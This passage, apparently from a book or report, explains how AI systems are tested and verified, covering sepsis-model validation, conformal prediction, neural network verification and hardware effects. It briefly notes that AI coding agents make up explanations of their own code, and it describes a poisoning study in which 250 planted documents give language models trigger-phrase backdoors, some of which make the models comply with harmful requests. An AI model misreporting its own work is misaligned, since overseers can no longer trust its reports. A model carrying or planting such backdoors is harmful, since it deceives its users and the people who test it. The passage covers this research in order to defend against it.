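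Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the two results measure different things. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores from after the intervention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about the definition and timing of sepsis. The drop to 0.63 therefore reflects changes in both hospital and definition, so it doesn't measure distribution shift alone. It is good evidence that a hospital should check whether the supplier's test measured what the hospital needs.

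Later research gives clearer reasons to test the model at each site. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first version have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

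Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But the alert threshold needed to detect 60% of sepsis cases still differed widely between sites. It was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have detected fewer cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

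Wong and colleagues also compared the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no group that departed far from that pattern.

The same study shows how many cases a stated limit can exclude. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if the results of a standard blood test aren't available yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without those results. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and about 10% at Emory. The model's sensitivity among the remaining cases was 60% at both sites. A hospital that read only that figure would miss that the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

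These results call for caution. The researchers counted only patients who received cultures and antibiotics, so they missed any sepsis that nobody treated. The alerts were also live during the study and may have influenced who received them. Even so, a test on real patients at four health systems is much stronger evidence than a supplier's information sheet. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

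### Noticing shift after the tests

A site test covers only the patients of a particular period. To see whether the data have changed since then, the team can train a second model to distinguish old photographs from new ones. The team mixes the two sets, labels each photograph by period, trains the second model on half of the mixture and tests it on the rest. If the second model does clearly better than guessing, the data have changed. The method takes little work because it needs no diagnoses, but it assumes that the team has fair samples from both periods.

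The test also detects harmless changes, such as a new date stamp in the corner of each photograph. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of shifts connected with COVID-19, applied this test and another standard one to a range of prediction tasks. Both tests detected shift in every task, but neither could distinguish the tasks in which the models' stated uncertainty had become worthless from those in which it still held. When such a test detects a shift, the team should ask a specialist to grade a sample of recent photographs, because the team can tell whether the model's accuracy has fallen only by comparing its answers with correct ones.

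Comparing whole sets also won't protect an individual patient from one bad photograph. Steimers and Schneider explain that the model's own confidence can fail here too, because a score far from the model's dividing line between healthy and diseased suggests a reliable answer only where there were plenty of training data. Elsewhere, the position of the line depends largely on how the model happens to fill gaps in the data. The woman of 254 centimetres is an example of the same problem with one variable.

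A separate detector can look for unfamiliar photographs. One method uses the numbers with which a network summarises each image.

1. The team sets aside 999 ordinary photographs from the clinic that it did not use in training.
2. For each one, it calculates the distance between its summary and that of the most similar training photograph. A large distance means an unfamiliar photograph.
3. It sorts the 999 distances and takes the 990th smallest as the cutoff.
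4. In use, the system flags any photograph with a distance above the cutoff.

If a new photograph is as ordinary as the 999, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top 10 and causing a false alarm. A clinic that takes 200 photographs a day should expect about two false alarms. This assumes that ordinary photographs keep coming from the same source as the 999.

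It guarantees nothing about the unusual photographs. The network developed its summary through training to grade disease, and if dust made no difference to that task in training, a dusty photograph may have almost the same summary as a clean one. The team has to measure the detection rate by feeding in photographs with the problems on its list, and it still won't know the rate for other problems. It also has to decide what happens to a flagged photograph, for example whether a nurse takes another or a specialist reads it.

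### Attaching an uncertainty to each answer

Some photographs are familiar but hard to grade. Conformal prediction handles these by giving a set of possible answers instead of one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version. Suppose the eye model assigns a probability to each of four grades (none, mild, moderate and severe), and the team wants the set to contain the correct grade 90% of the time.

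1. The team sets aside 500 graded photographs that the model hasn't seen.
2. For each photograph, it calculates an error score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct grade. If the model gave it 0.7, the score is 0.3.
3. It sorts the scores and finds the one in position (500 + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, which is the 451st smallest. Suppose that this score is 0.80.
4. For a new photograph, it includes every grade with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

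If the model gives a new photograph 0.70 for moderate, 0.22 for severe, 0.06 for mild and 0.02 for none, the answer is "moderate or severe". A doctor can see from this that severe disease is still possible.

The new photograph's score is equally likely to take any of 501 places in the ranking, and the set contains the correct grade if the score takes one of the lowest 451, so the probability that it does is 451/501, or just over 90%. This calculation doesn't depend on any property of the model, so the guarantee holds even for a very bad one. However, a bad model produces large sets, and a set of all four grades is useless even though it contains the correct one.

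The guarantee holds only if the new photograph and the 500 come from the same source, and it applies only to the average over all patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives an example in which 95% of patients are white and 5% are Black. The sets could contain the correct answer for 92% of white patients and 62% of Black patients and still meet the 90% target overall. If the smaller group made up 40% of a clinic's patients, as in the earlier example, the average would fall to 80%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) also describes how coverage (the share of sets that contain the correct answer) falls below the target when a harder group becomes more common and rises above it when an easier one does.

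Mehrtens and colleagues found the problem in real images too. On photographs of seven skin conditions, coverage met the overall target, but it was too high for ordinary moles and too low for melanoma, a dangerous cancer. They also trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three medical centres and applied them to two others. Coverage met the target at the original centres but fell short at the new ones. It also fell short when they kept the original images but changed the proportion with tumours. After they repeated the calibration (steps 1 to 3) with 1,000 images from the new centres, coverage returned to the target. This remedy is practical, but it requires someone to label images at every site.

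In other studies the failures were much larger. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) moved models for chronic kidney disease from one dataset to another with a target coverage of 90%, but coverage on the new data was between 22% and 25%. Two of the models gave a single, apparently certain answer for almost every patient, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. In the COVID-19 case study, coverage ranged from 84% to nearly 100% before the shift and from 12% to 100% after it, so a good result before deployment gave little indication of which tasks would fail.

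The kidney study recommends monitoring coverage because a collapse gives the operator an immediate signal of shift. The signal is easy to understand but rarely immediate, because nobody can calculate coverage until the correct diagnoses arrive, which could take months for a slow disease. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows how to use new data without diagnoses to estimate the loss of coverage. Other methods adjust the sets as results come in. One of these restored the average coverage in the COVID-19 case study but made the sets substantially less informative.

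Conformal prediction is least useful when there are only two possible answers. Mehrtens and colleagues show that a system could meet a 90% coverage guarantee by being right 80% of the time, wrong 10% of the time and answering "healthy or diseased" the rest of the time. It could also do so by answering "healthy or diseased" for nine patients in ten and being wrong about the tenth. A clinic deciding only whether to refer a patient would get nothing from the second system, even though it meets its guarantee. The technique suits models with many possible answers and a supply of recent local data. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that coverage can fall below target in practice when local data are scarce.

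### Testing at the boundary on purpose

Site tests and calibration use whatever data happen to arrive. In adversarial testing, people deliberately create difficult conditions to find out how the system fails. This is the vehicle security expert's job, but testers need not imagine a criminal. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. For the eye clinic, misuse could be a nurse photographing a child, or a doctor treating a clear result as proof that the patient has no eye disease of any kind. Crabtree and colleagues doubt that developers can find such risks without widespread adversarial testing, but watching a few clinics use the system for a week would probably reveal many of them more cheaply.

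The security expert said that bright light aimed at a car's sensors could overwhelm them and make the car brake for no reason, and that flashing headlights might be enough. He was warning from experience and gave no measurements. Researchers have measured the opposite error, in which light makes a detector miss something that is there.

*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) starts from 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Driver distraction was a primary cause, but neither the industry nor the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, had disclosed the technical factors. The researchers put emergency lights on cars and filmed the cars with the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance systems, first with the lights off and then on. They ran four openly available object detectors on the footage. A detector gives each object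 a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the driving software can ignore objects that score below a threshold.

In footage from a Tesla Model 3, the detectors' confidence that a car was present stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. When the lights came on, confidence rose and fell with the flashes, dropping below 0.4 for three of the detectors. In one pair of frames, it was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame didn't compensate for these drops.

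They also varied one condition at a time, which is the most useful part of the design for other teams. They filmed the same car from the same spot every 15 minutes as daylight faded. With the emergency lights on, one detector's lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in darkness. A team that had tested only by day would have reported that the lights made little difference. Knowing the cause also helped the researchers design a remedy. A filter for the glare and a retrained copy of the detector raised average confidence by 0.20 for two of the detectors.

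The experiment doesn't explain the crashes, because Feldman and colleagues had the cars' cameras but not the carmakers' own detectors, which they acknowledge may behave differently. NHTSA replied that it knew of some systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". Tesla said that adversarial changes to the environment were outside its programme for reporting security flaws. That may be correct for a security programme, but it doesn't help a safety team, because police cars with their lights on are common on roads and belong in the operating conditions.

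Corrupted training data are harder to find because the model can behave normally under all ordinary conditions. Large language models learn from text from the public web, where an attacker can place documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many documents it takes to create a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They planted a harmless fault that made the models produce gibberish after the phrase.

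Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to corrupt. Souly and colleagues found that 250 malicious documents were enough to corrupt models of every size they tested, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents. In smaller experiments on later training, when developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, the number of bad examples also mattered more than their share. Those examples trained the model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present.

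These results are strong for the models tested, but they don't show that 250 documents would corrupt a model far larger than 13 billion parameters, or that a more complicated fault would be as easy to plant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors. More important for a product team, a model with a backdoor can pass the team's tests by subgroup, site and equipment, because none of them contains the trigger phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to come across it, so the team also needs to know where the model and its training data came from.

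Adversarial testing can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen, because testers choose conditions for their difficulty rather than their frequency. To estimate how often emergency lights will cause a failure, a carmaker would need to know how often its cars encounter them, in what light, and how often failing to detect them leads to a failure to brake. As with the search for dangerous abilities in general-purpose models, a test that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none. Even thousands of attempts cover a tiny part of what a camera might see, so for some properties engineers instead try to prove mathematically that no input within a stated range can cause a failure.

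## What proofs and tests of the software can show

A test covers only the inputs that somebody ran, while a proof can cover every input in a stated range, including ones no tester would think of. But a proof needs an exact statement of what the software should do. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026), a set of lecture slides on checking generated code, compares the main methods. Testing produces concrete examples of failure but can't show that no others exist. Sound static analysis, in which one program examines another's code without running it, can show that certain errors are absent but raises false alarms. Formal verification produces a mathematical proof that a computer can check, but describing the program and its surroundings precisely enough takes a lot of work.

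Developers largely decide for themselves which of these methods to use. The device company's director of research told Crabtree and colleagues that certification bodies could ask for the source code but lack the expertise to read it, and that they check only whether the company ran its development process properly.

### Checking a model that has no specification

*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a report for the US Navy, describes two ways to write a specification. A specification can define which output belongs to each input, or it can give the rules that the computation must follow. Either works for the part of the eye-screening system that files results. For example, a programmer can check the code against the rule "Store each result under the patient number attached to the photograph."

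Nobody can write such a rule for the part that grades photographs. If doctors could define a diseased retina by the brightness of each pixel, the developers wouldn't need a learned model. Instead, the developers choose labelled examples and a training objective, a formula for how far the model's answers are from the labels. Neither provides a correct answer for checking the model's grade on a new photograph.

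Accurate examples can also teach the wrong behaviour. Kroll and Berzins recount a project to help emergency doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. One model, made of readable rules, treated asthma as a sign of low risk, although asthma makes complications from pneumonia more likely. The asthma patients in the data had done well because hospitals admitted them immediately, and some put them straight into critical care. The data didn't record this policy. A proof that the model matched its data would have been valid, but a hospital that relied on the model might still have sent asthma patients home.

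Engineers can still prove narrower statements about a model. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls these "properties" rather than "specifications". The most common property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. Robustness is useful in an eye grader because two photographs of the same eye always differ slightly. But it covers only a small part of what a clinic means by correct grading. If the model misses the disease in the original photograph, a proof of robustness shows that the model will also miss it in every slightly altered copy.

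### A proof about a very small network

A neural network, the usual kind of model for images, passes numbers through layers of simple calculations. Many networks use a step called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. This invented network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one output, y:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ − 0.5 × h₂

Suppose a positive y means "refer the patient". At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both h₁ and h₂ are 1, so y is 0.5 and the system refers the patient. We want to prove that y stays positive when each input moves by up to 0.1. Testing every such input is impossible because there are infinitely many. Interval bound propagation works with ranges instead.

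1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. Their sum and their difference therefore both lie between 0.8 and 1.2. ReLU changes nothing because both are positive.
3. The lowest possible y combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which gives 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The highest is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8.

The output can't fall below 0.2, so the property is proved. The true range is narrower, from 0.3 to 0.7, but the proof only needs the lower limit to be above zero.

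If each input can move by up to 0.2, the sum and the difference each lie between 0.6 and 1.4. The method gives a lower limit of 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so it can't prove the property. Yet the property is true, because the real minimum is 0.1. The calculation combined an h₁ of 0.6 with an h₂ of 1.4, but no input produces both. The sum is 0.6 only when x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is −0.2, and at that point h₂ is 1.0.

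One remedy, called branch and bound, is to divide the range and bound each piece separately. For x₁ between 0.8 and 0.95, the lower limit is 0.6 − 0.575 = 0.025. For x₁ between 0.95 and 1.2, it is 0.75 − 0.7 = 0.05. Both limits are positive, which proves the property for the whole range. Another remedy is to keep the formulas instead of reducing them to ranges at each step. ReLU changes nothing here, so y equals 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂, which has a minimum of 0.1.

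If the inputs can move by 0.3, the property is false. The counterexample x₁ = 0.7, x₂ = −0.3 gives y = −0.1, which anyone can confirm by running the network. A verification tool can end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer. A team shouldn't treat "no answer" as evidence of a fault or of safety.

Dividing the range is easy with two inputs and two ReLUs. But a large network can have millions of ReLUs, and each one that could receive either a positive or a negative input can double the number of cases.

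### How large a network the tools can handle

Research groups compare their tools every year at VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each problem consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with a refined version of the formula method. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

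The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 of the network's properties, which allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. Tools have also clearly improved on a much older problem, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. When researchers first checked these networks' 186 properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them with a limit of about two minutes per property.

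These results are impressive, but the 94% figure doesn't estimate the chance that a tool will answer a development team's own question. Contestants proposed many of the problems and voted on which to include in the main track, and several organisers also entered tools. Nearly a third of the problems involve text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Even VGG-16 has only about a hundredth as many parameters as the largest language models in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues.

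Modern language models use a design called the transformer, which is harder to verify. The competition's set of transformers for classifying images has just two networks, each with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Their designers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. The two networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

General-purpose proof assistants, programs that help mathematicians construct proofs and that check each step, have even more trouble with large networks. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing down a network in a proof assistant may crash the program. PyTorch, a common library for building networks, also has more than 3,500 types of operation that the proof assistant might need to support.

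Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but they usually give up some accuracy. One such network in the competition's problem set correctly classifies 83.5% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. It provably stays correct on 66.0% of them when each pixel may change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A similar network, trained for changes of up to 8/255, scores 57.2% and 35.5%. In a medical device, the lost accuracy could do more harm than the added robustness prevents.

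Verification is also useful when it fails to prove a property, because it can find counterexamples that test scores do not reveal. The competition included 45 robustness properties of three networks that recognise traffic signs. Two of those networks classify more than 95% of German test signs correctly. The winning tool found counterexamples to 36 of the properties, and no tool proved any of the 45.

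### What a proof leaves out

A proved property may be too narrow to matter. One group of networks in the competition recognises objects indoors, and the properties to be proved require the answer to stay the same when the camera moves by a tiny amount, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winning tool proved 93 of these 100 properties, but they don't cover the much larger movements of a camera held by a nurse.

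The verified component may also be a small part of the product. The competition's text classifiers are meant to screen messages for chatbots, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each message into 30 numbers, and the classifier uses only those numbers. The designers reworded and misspelled each message, converted the variants into numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A proof covers every point in that box, but not the language model that produced the numbers or any rewording that falls outside the box. A counterexample found in the box may not correspond to any real message.

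Proofs about a network can also leave out its surroundings. A braking network might provably output "brake" for every image in a stated range, but whether the car stops in time also depends on its speed, the road and the brakes. VNN-COMP checks networks on their own. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a companion competition that checks a network together with the system it controls, where each action changes the next input. This is closer to what a safety engineer needs to know, but the proof then also depends on the equations that describe the system.

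Most proofs about networks use exact arithmetic, but computers round their numbers. On most computers, 0.1 + 0.2 gives slightly more than 0.3. Rounding doesn't threaten the proof about the small network above, whose output stayed at least 0.2 above zero, but it can matter when the margin is close to zero. In earlier years, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so the rules could count two tools as correct when one proved a property and the other disproved it. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the limits exactly, and they specify which software recalculates the output. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on the details of the calculation.

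*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network verification techniques cannot certify that the software running a network is free of faults. It provides 912 test problems written in ordinary C code, with floating-point rounding included, so that tools can check the program itself. The largest network has about 170,000 parameters, about 1/800 as many as VGG-16.

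Ordinary verified software has similar gaps. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Each came with a proof, but the researchers found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most of the mistaken assumptions behind the bugs concerned the boundary between verified and unverified code. For example, one system could go wrong if the network delivered the same message twice, as real networks sometimes do.

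Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Such errors are common in unverified systems, so the study is not an argument against proofs. They also built a toolkit to test the proofs' assumptions, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. A development team can similarly list each proof's assumptions and test them. For the eye-screening system, the tests might cover duplicate photographs, a missing patient number and a loss of power while the software is saving a result.

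The verification tool can have bugs too. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result. The winner gave one, another leading tool gave 94, and an early prototype called Agate gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. These counts include claimed violations without a valid counterexample. Such errors are less dangerous than false proofs because a developer can run the supposed counterexample and see that it doesn't cause a violation.

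A false proof is harder to catch. If one tool reports that a property holds and no other tool finds a counterexample, the organisers usually cannot tell whether the report is correct. The designers of some competition problems therefore plant counterexamples that are hard to find. A better long-term remedy is for each tool to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for proofs from Marabou, a network verifier. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require checkable proofs from all contestants.

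### Code and proofs written by AI

Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, in two months with an AI programming assistant. The tool solved 3,108 problems in the main track, only 56 fewer than the winner, and had no recorded incorrect results. This is strong evidence that AI-written code can do difficult technical work. But the competition provided conditions that many projects lack, including thousands of precisely stated problems, a way to check every counterexample and a dozen rival tools whose answers could be compared with Vibecheck's.

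Vojdani's slides show what can happen without such checks. He had asked an AI agent to build and validate a program, and he complained to it when the program's own demonstration immediately produced output he didn't expect. He lists counterexamples and explanations as the evidence that AI agents produce, and "makes stuff up" as their weakness. A counterexample is still useful because a developer can run it, but an explanation of why the code is correct needs an independent check.

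An AI system can also write a formal proof, which a proof checker accepts or rejects regardless of who wrote it. This removes much of the need to trust the system's reasoning, but the checker can't determine whether the specification expresses what people want. For example, a developer might ask for a proof that the eye-screening software never files a result under the wrong patient. A program that files no results would meet this specification. If the same AI system writes the specification, the code and the proof, all three can contain the same misunderstanding.

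Somebody who knows the clinic's work therefore has to read the specification, which is often much shorter than the code. They can also test the specification by writing a few deliberately bad programs, such as one that files nothing and one that files every result twice. If any of these programs satisfies the specification, a requirement is missing.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs from individual components to the effects of powerful AI systems on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability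 of harm rather than a proof that no harm will occur.

Their main reason is that tests can't rule out dangerous behaviour. For a system that could cause a catastrophe, they want the quantitative assurance that engineers expect in other safety-critical fields. AI could make the programme more practical by helping people write the world models and proofs.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and that the physical world is too complicated to describe accurately enough in symbols. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for example, someone would need to model its effects on the human body in all the relevant detail and measure the starting conditions, such as the state of a particular patient. Kroll and Berzins raise a related concern that safety claims about existing systems rest on assumptions that are hard to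 validate and may stop being true.

Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it is cautious. In a simplified example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs a stopping distance of v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the grip of the tyres on the road. On a dry road, where μ is typically 0.7, the car stops in about 29 metres. An engineer who can't predict the grip exactly could assume only that μ is at least 0.3 and require a gap of 68 metres. The proof then covers every road with at least that much grip. It doesn't cover ice, where a μ of 0.1 gives a stopping distance of about 204 metres. If the engineer extends the assumption to include ice, the car has to leave so much space that it may be useless in town.

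They also propose checking the assumptions while the system runs. If the car measures less grip than the proof requires, a simpler controller can slow it down. Kroll and Berzins describe a version of this for systems that learn by trial and error. Engineers verify which actions are safe in each state, and a monitor blocks all others, so they don't have to prove anything about the complicated learned controller. This works only if the monitor identifies the state correctly and a safe action is always available, and an aircraft in flight can't stop the way a car usually can.

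The disagreement is therefore partly about which harms people can define in measurable terms. The programme already works on a small scale for physical control with a few variables. One set of problems in VNN-COMP combined small control networks with equations for the systems they control, and each system had between two and six variables. The properties covered every state within fixed limits, and the winning tool proved six of the 12 properties and disproved the other six. Nobody has comparable equations for how a chatbot's medical advice affects a patient, and "does no harm" is not yet a mathematical statement. Dickson's objection is much stronger there, and better proof software would not resolve it.

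### How much a run of successful tests shows

Where proofs are unavailable, a team may hope to show through testing that failures are rare. Suppose that each test has a probability p of failure and that the tests are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the chance of another. The probability of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives, for small p,

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, a run of 300 successes would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works for hours or miles without a failure.

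| Claim about the failure rate | Testing needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 photographs | 300 photographs |
| Below 1 in 10,000 photographs | 30,000 photographs |
| Below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Below 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

The last row is close to the standard that aviation regulators apply to catastrophic failures. One unit running day and night would need about 340,000 years to complete the test, and 10,000 units would need 34 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion.

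The figure for driving comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They took the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers and calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show a lower rate. A fleet of 100 cars, driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. A fleet of 2,000 would take less than eight months, but a test that large would be much like an ordinary commercial service and would expose the public to whatever risk the cars pose.

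These calculations are valid only if the tests are independent. If 300 photographs consist of ten shots of each of 30 eyes, and the ten shots of an eye always succeed or fail together, the team has only 30 independent tests. The limit on the failure rate is then about 10%, not 1%.

The test conditions must also match the conditions of use. A carmaker that tested only by day could drive billions of miles without finding the weakness at night that Feldman and colleagues measured. The security expert in the Crabtree study doubted that testing could settle such questions for large connected systems, because nobody can measure their complexity. He said that an engineer still needs an answer in case of a court hearing, but he didn't know how to provide one.

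The team must also notice every failure. A crash is obvious, but if the system misses a patient's eye disease, the patient may go elsewhere and the clinic may never learn of the error. A run with no reported failures can therefore include several real ones.

Finally, the software has to stay the same. Strictly, tests of the old version don't count towards an updated one, so testing has to start again. Engineers can reuse old results if they can show that the change doesn't affect the behaviour they tested, but this is difficult for a retrained model, because training can alter every parameter. Even without an update, results from the developer's workstation apply to a clinic's tablet only if the software behaves the same way on both.

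## Testing the model on the hardware it will run on

The device company's director of research told Crabtree and colleagues that a medical software company that makes no hardware might answer a complaint about a tablet with "I'm not responsible for the iPad" and send the customer to Apple. This makes European and American regulators uncomfortable, because it leaves open who deals with a fault that appears only in the Android version of a program. The director could still see the company's reasoning, since a program that runs on both Apple and Android devices hardly seems to depend on either.

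The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states, assigns testing on the intended hardware to the software's maker. Its guidance *Medical Device Software (MDSW)* (2023) covers apps that depend on a camera or other sensor, including one inside an ordinary phone or watch. The app's maker is responsible for the safety and performance of that phone or watch when people use it with the app, and needs clinical evidence for every intended configuration, including every platform the software runs on. If the camera is a certified medical device, the app's maker can rely on the certification but still has to test the two together. The guidance isn't legally binding, and its definition of hardware leaves out desktop computers and cloud servers.

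The director also recalled a firm that wanted to sell AI for medical images but made no camera. When the FDA asked what the firm had tested its software on, the firm named one camera model from one vendor, and the FDA let it sell the software for that model only. This is one person's account, but the logic is sound because the firm had evidence for only that camera. Britain's MHRA similarly expects makers of stand-alone software to show that it is compatible with the hardware they recommend.

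### Why the same model can give different answers

A different camera, with its own lens, sensor and image compression, changes the photographs that reach the model. But even when two computers receive an identical file, the same model can give different answers. A common cause is rounding, which happens after each step, so the order of a sum can change its result:

- (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ = 0
- (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 = 0.1

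In the usual 64-bit format, the numbers a computer can store near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ changes nothing. Subtracting 10²⁰ afterwards gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 0.1 gives 0.1. The sums inside a model are much less extreme, and the differences caused by the order of addition are usually tiny, but they can grow as they pass through the model's layers. They matter most when two possible answers have almost equal scores.

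The order in which numbers are added depends partly on the compiler, the program that translates a developer's code into instructions for a particular chip. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) explains that XLA, a compiler for AI models, doesn't fix this order, so its versions for different chips may add the same numbers in different orders. The default precision for one common type of multiplication also differs between chips. It is 8 binary digits on Google's AI chips (TPUs), 11 on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and 24 on ordinary processors.

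Developers also reduce precision on purpose, to fit a model onto a small device. Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, tested small language models on multiple-choice questions about what a drone should do next. They stored each number in a model in 4 bits instead of 16. LFM2 2.6B's accuracy fell only from 69.6% to 68.35%, but SmolLM2 1.7B's fell from 36.45% to 16.45%. Their first 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma produced results that weren't numbers. A model in that state can still return something that looks like an answer, so a team that checked only the score might blame the model instead of the conversion. A corrected copy scored 70.2%, the best result among the models that answer in text.

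Whole-number arithmetic does not always remove these differences, even though adding whole numbers requires no rounding. *MLVC* (2026), a study of video compression with neural networks, passed random inputs through a simple whole-number network on different devices, and the outputs differed for most combinations of device, software and precision. A likely cause is the conversion into and out of whole numbers, where devices can round differently.

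Some differences between chips are mistakes in their software. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the outputs of 87,840 models on chips from different manufacturers. An operation for training image models appeared to give wrong results on one platform, while the results on all the other platforms matched. For certain inputs, another operation always gave the same result on Nvidia's hardware but three different results in 10,000 runs on AMD's.

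A damaged chip can also return a wrong number without crashing. Developers can check for this by comparing supposedly identical units. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), two versions of Nvidia's A100 gave exactly the same results for a language model, and so did three products that share the newer H100 design. If one of a clinic's tablets gives different results from the others with the same software and settings, the developer should suspect that unit.

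### How many answers change

Michelson and colleagues also ran the same model file on a Mac and on a Qualcomm circuit board, to find out whether tests at a desk predict results on drone hardware. LFM2 scored 69.3% on the Mac and 68.3% on the board. A team that looked only at those scores might well approve the board without seeing that the model gave different answers to 224 of the 1,999 questions it processed. Between the Mac and the board, 79 right answers became wrong, 59 wrong answers became right, and 86 wrong answers changed to other wrong answers.

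The researchers then reran 20 of the changed questions three times on each machine. All 20 disagreements recurred every time. Because each machine kept giving the same answers, repeated testing on the Mac alone would not have revealed the problem. Another model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, changed only 56 answers, which suggests that a team has to measure the rate for its own model.

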